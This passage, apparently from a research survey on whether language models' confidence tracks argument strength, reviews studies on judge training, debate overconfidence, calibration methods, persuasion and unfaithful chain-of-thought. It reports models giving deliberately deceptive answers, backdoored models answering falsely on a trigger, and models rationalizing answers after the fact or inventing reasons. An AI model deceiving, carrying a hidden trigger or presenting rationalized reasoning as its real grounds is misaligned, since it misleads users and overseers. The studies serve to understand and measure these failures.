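Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could do well on LMCA by recognising who wrote an objection, because objections written by models are disproportionately weak and the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reduces this problem by using 763 objections, all written by people, so that a model can't improve its score by marking down prose that sounds like a model's.

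*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests the problem more directly by further training Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on the LMCA ratings. The model is prompted to give a single digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8, the rating is 7. Training shifted the probability towards the expert's rating.

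The researchers measured how often the judge put two objections to the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the difference between the expert's ratings. They split the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and the trained judge beat the untrained model every time. It closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. One test set contained 100 objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave the 58 model-written ones an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or above. It gave the 42 human-written ones an average of 0.62 and rated 10% of them that high. After training, it rated none at 0.9 or above. The higher ratings for model-written objections fit the suspicion that models mistake fluent prose for good argument. But LMCA's model-written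 objections were chosen using judge models, and some that the judges had overrated were deliberately kept, so these objections may be harder to recognise as bad.

The researchers then reworded the objections. The judge kept its advantage over the untrained model, which it should have lost if it had merely memorised the phrasing of bad objections. Its ratings of individual objections also barely changed, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, because the untrained model's ratings were almost as stable and it rated junk objections 0.72. The lasting advantage is better evidence, because the judge could keep it only by continuing to separate good objections from bad ones.

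Results were less clear when the objections were translated into Mandarin. The trained judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five test sets, possibly because training stopped too early. On one test set, the untrained model's error on the translations was 0.098, and training reduced it to 0.084 after three passes through the data and 0.055 after twelve.

So the judge probably didn't learn particular phrases, but it may have learned other aspects of style. A reworded objection can be as fluent as the original, cite as many examples and sound as confident, and the researchers accept that a judge could rely on cues that survive rewording. A harder test would keep the style and change the substance, as the two objections about Aunt Dahlia nearly do.

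Reasoning before rating may also have become more useful. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that extended reasoning made little difference and sometimes made results worse. Claude Sonnet 4's ranking error, for instance, rose from 0.098 to 0.112. They guessed that companies had trained models to reason mainly about mathematics and code, and that the skill hadn't carried over. In a later small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050.

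### Agreement with raters and correctness

All these results measure agreement with a few people, which isn't the same as being right. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections in LMCA. If she undervalues some kind of argument, a model that also undervalues it will score higher than one that doesn't.

Cooper and colleagues reply by citing tests in which several people rated the same objections. In one test, four people rated 52 objections and two others rated some of them. They first worked independently, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument itself. The researchers measured how far ratings were from the final group average, averaging across the rubric's scores and treating centrality times strength as one score. The raters' initial ratings were 0.081 to 0.127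 away, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away.

The final figures probably overstate the agreement. People who argue for hours may converge partly because they are tired of arguing, and each person's rating is compared with an average that includes it. Ratings from before any discussion are better evidence. On 209 objections that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by about 0.208. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, at 0.159 and 0.151.

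The raters were therefore measuring something they could all see, not just recording personal taste. In the discussion, they even came to agree closely on the strength of an objection while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true. But the four main raters work on the same team and used the same rubric, so they could share a blind spot. The researchers concede that different raters might have produced different results. Ratings from philosophers with no connection to the team would be a useful check.

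The raters still disagreed in some cases after the discussion. In one, the position was that the state should force residential districts to match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The four raters' overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone who proposed such a policy must already have considered that right.

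The raters found strength hardest to judge between about 0.2 and 0.8. Near 0 and 1, discussion usually revealed a definite reason for any difference. In cases like Aunt Dahlia's syllogism, anyone can check the logic, so the rating doesn't depend on trusting the raters. It therefore makes sense to use objections from the two ends of the scale first when testing whether a model's confidence tracks argument strength.

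### Evidence grades in medicine

Medicine has scales for how well evidence supports a claim. Several large randomised trials count for more than one small study or a doctor's opinion, and bodies such as the US Preventive Services Task Force grade their recommendations. A claim with a high grade can still be false, since trials sometimes overturn practices that had looked well supported.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models can recognise these grades. He used three grading systems to put 20,611 clinical claims on a four-level scale (high, moderate, low and very low). He gave the claims to 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and trained a linear classifier to predict each claim's grade from the model's internal activity. This worked for every model, with a median AUROC of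 71.8% (chance is 50%).

When asked to state the grade, the models were right about 22% of the time, slightly worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. The classifier was right 47% of the time. Comparing these accuracies overstates the classifier's advantage, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time. Rank correlation with the true grade is more informative. It was about 0.34 for the classifier, −0.03 for the stated grades, and 0.08 for stated grades when the prompt included examples.

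The wording of the claims may explain why the models' internal activity predicts the strength of the evidence, so the predictions don't show that the models can tell how strong it is but fail to report it. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of characters in the claims reached an AUROC of 78.9%. Adding the models' internal activity to the word counts didn't improve the predictions for any of the 22 models. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifier on two of the grading systems and tested it on the third, its AUROC dropped to 52%, about chance. The smallest model gave the best predictions, which would be unexpected if the predictions depended on medical understanding.

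The signal therefore came largely from word choice. The models' internal activity reflects the words in a claim, and certain words happen to go with certain grades in this collection. Pushing the models' activity along the grade direction changed their stated certainty no more than pushing it in a random direction did. But the confidence direction that Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found in Gemma had a large effect on whether the model abstained.

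The failure of the stated grades is also weaker evidence than it looks. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports, where the grade depended on an automated estimate of each trial's risk of bias, ranked against the other trials in the collection. The models saw only a short statement of the finding. A medical expert would struggle to guess from one sentence how well the trial was run, let alone how it ranked among thousands of others. A fairer test would give the models details such as the number of patients and the study design, and check whether the stated grade changed with them.

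### Judging an argument and being convinced by it

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had earlier studied which evidence changes a model's answer in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They gave models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat contentious questions, for example whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each question came with two passages from real web pages, one supporting "yes" and the other "no", and they instructed the model to use only the text provided. They defined a passage's win rate as the share of pairings in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported.

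Relevance to the question mattered far more than the features people use to judge credibility. Adding a line at the top of a passage saying it was about the question substantially raised its win rate, although the line contained no evidence. Features such as scientific references generally had no effect or slightly lowered the win rate. When the researchers asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little connection with the win rates.

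A win rate shows what sways a model, but not whether the model was right to be swayed. LMCA adds expert ratings as a standard for comparison, and current models' ratings agree with them fairly well. The finding about credibility may also be out of date, at least for stated confidence, since models in the experiments by Kim and colleagues stated higher confidence after seeing reputable sources.

LMCA doesn't show whether the mismatch between ratings and answers has gone away, because it collects only ratings. A model could correctly rate an objection 0.95 and then defend the position with as much confidence as before. Kawada and Kellis found the reverse mismatch, with models adopting wrong answers that they had correctly rejected in a separate check. To see whether a model acts on its own judgement, a tester would have to record both its rating of the objection and its confidence in the position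 before and after the objection.

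## Equally fluent arguments for opposite conclusions

A tester can check whether a model's confidence follows the arguments by having it defend a claim in one conversation and the opposite claim in another. Only one of the claims can be true, so if the model becomes confident in whichever one it has just defended, its confidence depends on which side it was told to defend rather than on the evidence.

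### How to run the test

Suppose claim A is that starting school an hour later would raise exam marks in a certain town, and not-A is that it wouldn't. The test has five steps:

1. Ask the model in a new conversation how likely A is to be true.
2. In a second conversation, ask for the best case for A, and in a third, the best case for not-A. Both prompts set the same word limit, number of points and tone.
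3. At the end of each of these two conversations, ask how likely the defended claim is to be true.
4. Give both texts to a judge who doesn't know how the tester assigned the sides or which one the model favoured. The judge rates fluency and strength separately.
5. Show the model both texts in a new conversation and ask again how likely A is.

Using separate conversations stops the model from adjusting its second case, or its second confidence figure, to fit the first. Matching the texts' length and style stops the judge from rewarding the longer or more technical one. The order of the texts can also influence a judge, so the tester should show them in both orders. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this kind of layout in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with a second version of each debate that swaps the positions of the two answers and their arguments.

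Say the model starts at 60% for A. In one conversation it writes the case for A and then reports 85% for A, and in another it writes the case for not-A and then reports 80% for not-A. These add up to 165%, although the probabilities of a claim and its opposite should add up to 100%. Since 80% for not-A implies 20% for A, the model's confidence in A is 85% in the first conversation and 20% in the second.

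A single total of 165% isn't strictly a contradiction, because the model gave each confidence after reading a different text. In the earlier example, where a model makes a good case for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a good case justified raising its confidence from 50% to 82%. Good cases for both A and not-A would therefore justify a total of 164%. But failed attempts should lower the model's confidence, so by conservation of expected evidence the totals must average 100% over many questions if the tester counts the failures. An average of 165% over a hundred questions would mean that the model treats its own skill at arguing as evidence.

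The last step measures the combined effect of the two cases on the model's confidence. If confidence returns to about 60%, the two effects cancelled out. If it goes to 75%, the case for A had the larger effect, and the tester can check whether the judge also rated that case stronger.

### What follows from equal fluency

The inference from the test to a conclusion about fluency runs as follows:

1. The model wrote equally fluent cases for A and for not-A.
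2. One of these claims is false, so the model wrote a fluent case for a false claim.
3. The same thing happens on many other questions, so the model is about as likely to write fluently for a false claim as for a true one.
4. The fluency of its assigned arguments therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means that it carries no information about truth.

Establishing the third premise requires many questions, because one pair of texts shows only that a fluent argument can have a false conclusion. The conclusion also applies only to arguments for a side the model was told to take, which are weak evidence anyway. When a model is free to choose its side, its choice may be informative even if the quality of its writing is not.

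Equally fluent arguments can differ in strength. The argument for a later school day might cite a trial in forty schools that the judge can look up, while the argument against it relies on one headteacher's impression. So the judge has to check the facts and logic of each argument before rating its strength.

A model can argue equally fluently for opposite conclusions and still have a grounded view of which is true, just as a lawyer can give a good speech for a client she believes is guilty. If a model writes a smooth paragraph explaining why 12 × 8 − 15 is 83, but answers 81 with 99% confidence when asked for the truth, it passes the test.

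### Debates in which both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) is the closest thing to a large trial of the two-sided test. The researchers held 60 debates on six policy motions between pairs drawn from ten models. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. They then repeated the experiment with each model debating a copy of itself.

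| Opponent | Average opening bet | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates with both sides at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the odds given as 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

By the end of the debates between different models, the two sides' bets added up to about 167% on average, close to the total in the school example. Only one side can win, so well-calibrated bets must add up to 100% on average. Each debater placed its last bet before seeing its opponent's closing speech, but that doesn't explain the excess, because missing information should make some bets too high and others too low.

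A strong model may have good reason to expect to beat a weaker one, but it has no such reason when it faces a copy of itself. Models' confidence still rose by 11 points against their own copies. Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% removed the initial overconfidence on average, but their bets still rose by 7 points.

The judging was a weak part of the study. A panel of AI judges gave about 70% of the debates to the side opposing the motion, and the judges sometimes disagreed with each other or with their own earlier verdicts. The imbalance doesn't explain the high bets, because a debater who knew about it should have bet about 70% when opposing and 30% when proposing, which again averages 50%.

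People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though the students' estimates varied far more than the models' did. Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win cut the rise in their confidence over a debate to about 3 points.

The models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may bet more sensibly. A bigger problem for the two-sided test is that the models bet on whether they would win the debate. A model could be 83% sure of winning and still think the motion it defended was a bad idea.

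### Believing an answer and standing by it

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's belief in an answer separately from its commitment to it. Belief was how likely the model said the answer was to be factually correct, and commitment was how firmly it said it could defend the answer if challenged. Three open-weight models reported both with each answer, on a ten-step scale from 0.05 to 0.95. Some prompts asked for a correct answer, either in the ordinary way or as persuasively as possible. Others asked for a false answer, stated plainly, made to look honest, or given with as much confidence as the model could justify.

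On 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, Qwen3-32B reported a commitment of 0.44 and a belief of 0.07 when it gave deceptive answers meant to look honest. When it was asked for maximum confidence, its commitment rose to 0.85, but its belief was still only 0.05, the bottom of the scale. The other two models behaved similarly. So a model can defend a false answer without coming to believe it, as a model with a grounded view should.

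The prompt had told the model to give a false answer, so the model could report a low belief in that answer with almost no knowledge of the subject. Asad and colleagues checked this by showing each model its answer again in a new conversation, without the original instruction. On the dilemmas, Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B still put the chance that their false answers were correct at about 0.05. On two other sets of questions, belief usually rose without the instruction, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

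Those two sets also put models in situations that gave them a reason to mislead without instructing them to. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read the reasoning text and flagged deceptive answers. When Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash assessed their answers again in a new conversation, their average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for the flagged answers, depending on the model and the question set, and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. Part of this gap results from how the answers were flagged. GPT-5-Nano looked for deliberate deception and left out honest mistakes, so it would have tended to pick answers that the model already had reason to think false.

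Asking a model to be persuasive shouldn't change how likely its answer is to be true. But on one set of questions, the request raised Qwen's belief in its deceptive answers by 0.12, about as much as it raised the model's commitment. This is a milder version of the fault that the two-sided test is meant to detect, since the request gave the model a reason to sound sure but no evidence.

A tester who just asks for "confidence" may therefore get a number that mixes belief with commitment. Commitment seems to matter more to readers. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, 78% of the time they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. Belief was the better guide to honesty. For Qwen, it separated deceptive answers from the rest with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on the two sets of questions, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for commitment.

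Low belief can reveal a falsehood only if the model still recognises it as false. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. With that trigger, a Gemma model gave its false answers an average belief of 0.84 and a Qwen model 0.87. Both models were also highly committed to those answers. A model like this could pass the two-sided test even though training had implanted its view, because the view would stay the same whichever side the model had to argue.

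### Using rival answers to estimate confidence

If a model can make a good case for several answers, it should be less sure of any one of them. *Think Twice Before Trusting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to estimate a model's confidence. Its method first prompts the model to justify each possible answer as though it were correct. It then puts all the justifications into one prompt and has the model give the most likely answers with their probabilities. Because the order of the justifications affects the result, the method shuffles them several times and averages the probabilities.

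With GPT-3.5, this method separated right answers from wrong ones better than asking for the most likely answers with their probabilities. The AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84 on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and from 0.64 to 0.78 on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On two of the six datasets, averaging over several differently worded prompts worked better.

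The improvement seems to depend on making the model argue for rival answers. When Li and colleagues replaced the justifications with the same number of ordinary chains of reasoning, which could all reach the same answer, the AUROC on SNLI fell to 0.67. When they kept the justifications but didn't shuffle them, it fell to 0.71, so the order of the arguments influenced the model as well as their content.

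Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) dropped the justifications in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. Their method, DINCO, has the model generate rival answers and asks for its confidence in each one in a separate prompt. In their example, a model that has never heard of Kang Ji-hwan assigns 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They suggest that a model tends to accept whatever claim it is shown when it knows little about the subject. They point out that this isn't entirely irrational, since a claim may be some evidence for itself simply because somebody has made it.

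DINCO corrects for this tendency by dividing the model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in all the answers:

corrected confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢ × uᵢ × dᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the model's own answer and cᵢ is the confidence in rival i. The weight uᵢ is smaller for a rival that repeats other rivals, and dᵢ is smaller for one that doesn't contradict the original answer. With only the two birth years, the corrected confidence is 0.6 / 1.2, or 50%. The same division turns the 85% and 80% in the school example into 52% and 48%. If the total is below 1, the formula leaves the confidence unchanged, because the model may have failed to think of the right answer.

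The method then averages this figure with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. If seven of ten samples give 1980, the final confidence is the average of 0.5 and 0.7, or 0.6. On 1,000 trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88. With about ten calls to the model, DINCO did better than counting agreement among 100 samples.

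The method performed worse without access to token probabilities. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the full method had a calibration error of 0.089 and an AUROC of 0.79. The version that works through an ordinary chat window had a calibration error of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.61. Counting repeated answers gave an AUROC of 0.75, so someone with only a chat window could better identify which answers to distrust by asking the question several times.

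The two methods differ on whether the model sees the rival answers together. Wang and Stengel-Eskin keep them apart because a model that sees them all at once can use arithmetic to make its figures add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency they want to measure. When Li and colleagues put each justification in its own prompt, the results usually got worse. But they averaged the resulting figures and didn't divide by a total, so they never used the inconsistency that separate prompts reveal. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence against DINCO.

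Dividing by the total assumes that the model overrates each competing claim by about the same factor. It also doesn't correct a firmly held misconception. If a model gives 95% to a false answer and almost nothing to the alternatives, it will still be nearly as confident in that answer after the division.

### Whether true conclusions are easier to defend

If true claims are easier to defend, the better of two opposing arguments is some evidence for its conclusion, even when the same model wrote both. The AI safety via debate proposal relies on this. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that lies will be harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues provided some of the early evidence that debate can help judges who lack the relevant knowledge or expertise.

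However, the judge may not always reward truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compared models defending positions they had favoured beforehand with models defending positions they hadn't. The models were more persuasive on the side they favoured, but in direct comparisons, the arguments that went against their beliefs tended to be rated higher for quality. A judge in the two-sided test who scores how well each case is made could therefore prefer the side that contradicts the model's own beliefs.

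*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily rhetoric can change the outcome of a debate, using four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another used the same facts to accuse an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a particular weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding jargon, inserting logical fallacies, or fixing the reader's attention on an early piece of information. They did this for the correct side in some debates and the incorrect side in others.

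Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the study doesn't show which ones work. It also probably overstates the effect of typical rhetoric, because the researchers first tested the altered debates on six language models and kept only those that moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other.

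Participants picked the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. Overall accuracy was roughly 52%, barely better than chance. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of each story found most suspicious.

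If a judge prefers the true side 52% of the time, that preference has a likelihood ratio of 0.52 / 0.48, or about 1.1, and should barely change anyone's confidence. Among the participants who explained their choice, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A verdict from the first group has a ratio of about 3.3. It seems sensible to tell the judge in a two-sided test to check the evidence first, though these participants may just have been better at detective stories.

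People do no better when nobody argues the other side. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss some of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Being right made the model more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. The choice of questions may partly explain this. In a preliminary study, people got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so many of them had a tempting wrong answer for the model to defend.

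Whether the judge is a human or an AI may also matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between the two. The study's instructions to debaters forbid them to concede, so a judge can't learn from a debater running out of arguments and giving up.

### When equal quality is the aim

On political questions, developers may want a model to argue equally well for both sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing political positions, such as a request for a persuasive essay about Democratic or Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and also whether they acknowledged opposing views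 and whether the model refused to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Differences of a few points mean little, partly because the models ran with different settings and only some had system prompts. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also an Anthropic model grading its competitors. When GPT-5 graded some of the pairs, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the prompt asked.

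A high score here shows that a model will help both sides, but not whether its confidence follows the evidence, because the test doesn't measure confidence. Equal quality is a reasonable aim when people disagree about values, but many political arguments also depend on facts, and the evidence on those may be lopsided. If ten good trials found that later school days raise marks and one poor trial found that they don't, a model could produce equally strong cases only by leaving out evidence or inventing it. Training for even-handedness could also make the two-sided test harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to give each side the same care may write equally good cases even when it has good reason to prefer one. A tester would then have to rely on the model's confidence before and after each case.

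## Reversed questions and swapped conclusions

A model may not believe a claim it was assigned to defend, so testers also need to let it pick its own side. They can ask an ordinary question and then, in a separate conversation, ask a version with a different conclusion. For example, they can reverse a comparison, keep an argument's logical form but make its conclusion less believable, or replace a true theorem with a false one.

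### A claim and its negation

A model's confidence in a claim and its confidence in the claim's negation should add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that starting school an hour later would raise exam marks, and in another conversation gives a 55% chance that it wouldn't. The total is 125%. Unlike in the two-sided test, the model has the same information both times, so the only remaining justification for the excess is a slight one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that seeing a claim may be weak evidence for it.

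The excess sets a lower limit on the model's error. Let a be its confidence in the claim, b its confidence in the negation, and p the probability that a well-informed reader would give the claim. Whatever p is,

|a − p| + |b − (1 − p)| ≥ |a + b − 1|

The right-hand side is 0.25 in the example, so the errors in the two answers add up to at least 25 points, and at least one answer is off by 12.5 or more. The inequality sets no upper limit on the errors. A model that gives 2% to a true claim and 98% to its negation is coherent, even though both answers are off by 98 points. A program that answers 50% to everything is also coherent.

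ACCoRD, the part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index that measures consistency, applies the same idea to other rules of probability and preference. Cooper and colleagues ask separate instances of a model for probabilities or rankings and check whether the answers are consistent. One rule is that a claim can't be less likely than the same claim combined with another. If a model gives 30% to "the council will delay the school day" and 40% to "the council will delay the school day and marks will rise", at least one figure is wrong. Models wrote nearly 14,000 checks covering 18 types of constraint, but the index counts only the 567 that the researchers approved by hand.

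A perfectly consistent model would get an ACCoRD score of 100, and random guessing would get 0. In August 2026, the best models still scored well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when scores would level off. They treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning on those questions. This seems right, and it is useful for philosophical questions that have no answer key. But a model could still score 100 with a moral theory that is consistent and terrible.

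### Reversed comparisons

The answers to "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" can't both be "yes", and they can both be "no" only if X and Y are equal. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 frontier models from 2024 and 2025 on 4,834 such pairs. The questions compared fairly obscure books, films, people and places, for example asking whether one film came out later than another. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before saying yes or no.

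The researchers were looking for unfaithful reasoning, which is reasoning text that doesn't reflect what produced the answer. They flagged a pair of questions if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. Suppose a model says "yes" to 60% of the questions about film dates, when "yes" is correct for only half of them. Asked whether film A came out later than film B, it correctly says "yes" nine times out of ten. Asked the reverse, it correctly says "no" only three times out of ten. They would flag this pair because the gap is 60 points and the errors on the reversed question are wrong yeses, which match the model's lean.

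In a clear example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked the reversed question, the model still said "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In many of those it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A person could defend applying either standard to both questions, but not switching standards in a way that keeps the answer "no".

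The table shows how many pairs Arcuschin and colleagues flagged for some of the models, and how many of the flagged pairs involved switched arguments:

| Model | Pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs with switched arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 7.9% |
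| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% | 0% |

Accuracy alone doesn't account for these rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning was about as accurate as an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers flagged four times as many of its pairs. Training models to please users doesn't fully explain the rates either, because a Llama model without chat training had a higher rate (3.25%) than a related chat-trained model (2.09%).

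Longer reasoning slightly increased the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 0.04% with 1,024 tokens to 0.25% with 64,000. The model declined to commit to an answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions with the smaller limit and on 6.5% with the larger one. On some questions where it had concluded "I don't know" after shorter reasoning, it made up reasons for an answer when it reasoned for longer.

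### Ambiguous pairs

A reversed pair tests consistency only if the two questions are opposites. If a book has two editions of different lengths, a model could reasonably answer about a different edition each time. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o check each question for multiple readings, then check that answering "yes" to both questions in a pair, or "no" to both, would be a contradiction. They also required a minimum difference between the two values, to rule out near-ties. They inspected the results by hand and revised the filter five times. Earlier versions of the dataset had given unfaithfulness rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, so badly posed questions had caused a good part of the apparent unfaithfulness.

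To measure how well the filter worked, one of the researchers labelled 800 questions without seeing the filter's results. On new questions, the filter caught 45 of the 56 that the researcher considered ambiguous, but it also discarded 73 clear ones. About 2% of the pairs that passed the filter were still ambiguous by the researcher's deliberately strict standard.

Two per cent is small next to GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%, but nine of the 15 models had rates below 2%. Leftover ambiguity could in principle account for every flagged pair from those nine models, but it probably doesn't, because an ambiguous pair counts only if it also produces a large gap in the right direction. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

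When models could answer "N/A", ChatGPT-4o's rate of flagged pairs fell from 0.49% to 0.06%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%. On a separate set of places chosen to make "south of" and "east of" less debatable, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 9.06%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no flagged pairs. The evidence of inconsistency is therefore strong for the weaker models but limited for the best ones.

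### Rationalization or uneven recall

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the models rationalize post hoc, leaning towards an answer before they reason and then writing reasons for it. But the wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls. If a model recalls 1994 as a film's release date when the film comes first in the question and 1997 when it comes second, it could reason from each date without rationalizing and still contradict itself.

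Switched arguments are the best evidence against this alternative. In the Ajay River example, the model put both places in the right countries each time and changed only the standard of comparison. Across the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs had switched arguments but consistent facts, while a median of 52% had inconsistent facts but no switched arguments.

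The researchers flagged a pair of reversed questions only when the model did much better on one than on the other. We would therefore expect flagged pairs to have correct facts on one side and wrong facts on the other, whatever the cause. This weakens the researchers' argument that even the inconsistent facts look motivated because the model tends to cite the correct value for one question and an incorrect value for the reverse.

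They also tested whether the lean existed in Llama 3.3 70B before it began reasoning. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the model's internal activity while it read the prompt how often it would say "yes" to questions of that type. The best probe explained about two thirds of the variation on question types left out of its training, which suggests that the lean was partly in place before the model wrote anything. However, it was the best of many probes at different layers and positions, and some of the question types were closely related, such as the latitudes of American cities and of American counties. The researchers did not change the activity to see whether the answers changed too, and they say they haven't established which way the causation runs.

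Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the influence of prior beliefs in another way, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They treated the probabilities that a model gave to each multiple-choice option before reasoning as its beliefs, and measured the strength of those beliefs by their entropy. On their scale, two options at 50% each have an entropy of 1, while 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.08. They then split the process into two stages:

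P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Q is the question, R the reasoning text and A the answer. A prior belief could distort the step from Q to R, by making the model write one-sided reasoning, or the step from R to A, by making the model ignore that reasoning when it answers.

When Mistral-7B started out confident in its answer to a question of everyday knowledge, its reasoning was shorter, did less to rule out the other options and more often supported that answer. An honest reasoner would do the same on an easy question, but the pattern is worrying when the model started out confidently wrong, because it usually stayed wrong. The more confident it had been in a wrong answer, the more often its reasoning argued for a wrong answer. Its ability to follow its own reasoning declined much less, so most of the damage occurred when the model wrote the reasoning.

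Reasoning lowered Mistral's accuracy on these questions slightly, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on mathematical problems. Wan, Jia and Li suggest that prior belief matters less in mathematics, where formal rules constrain the steps. The models were small, and correlations can't show that belief caused the one-sided reasoning, but the results are consistent with post-hoc rationalization.

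Reversing a question can't reveal bad reasoning behind a correct answer, so Arcuschin and colleagues also examined solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive integer solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But it had tried only one example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. In a new conversation, the same model judged that deduction invalid.

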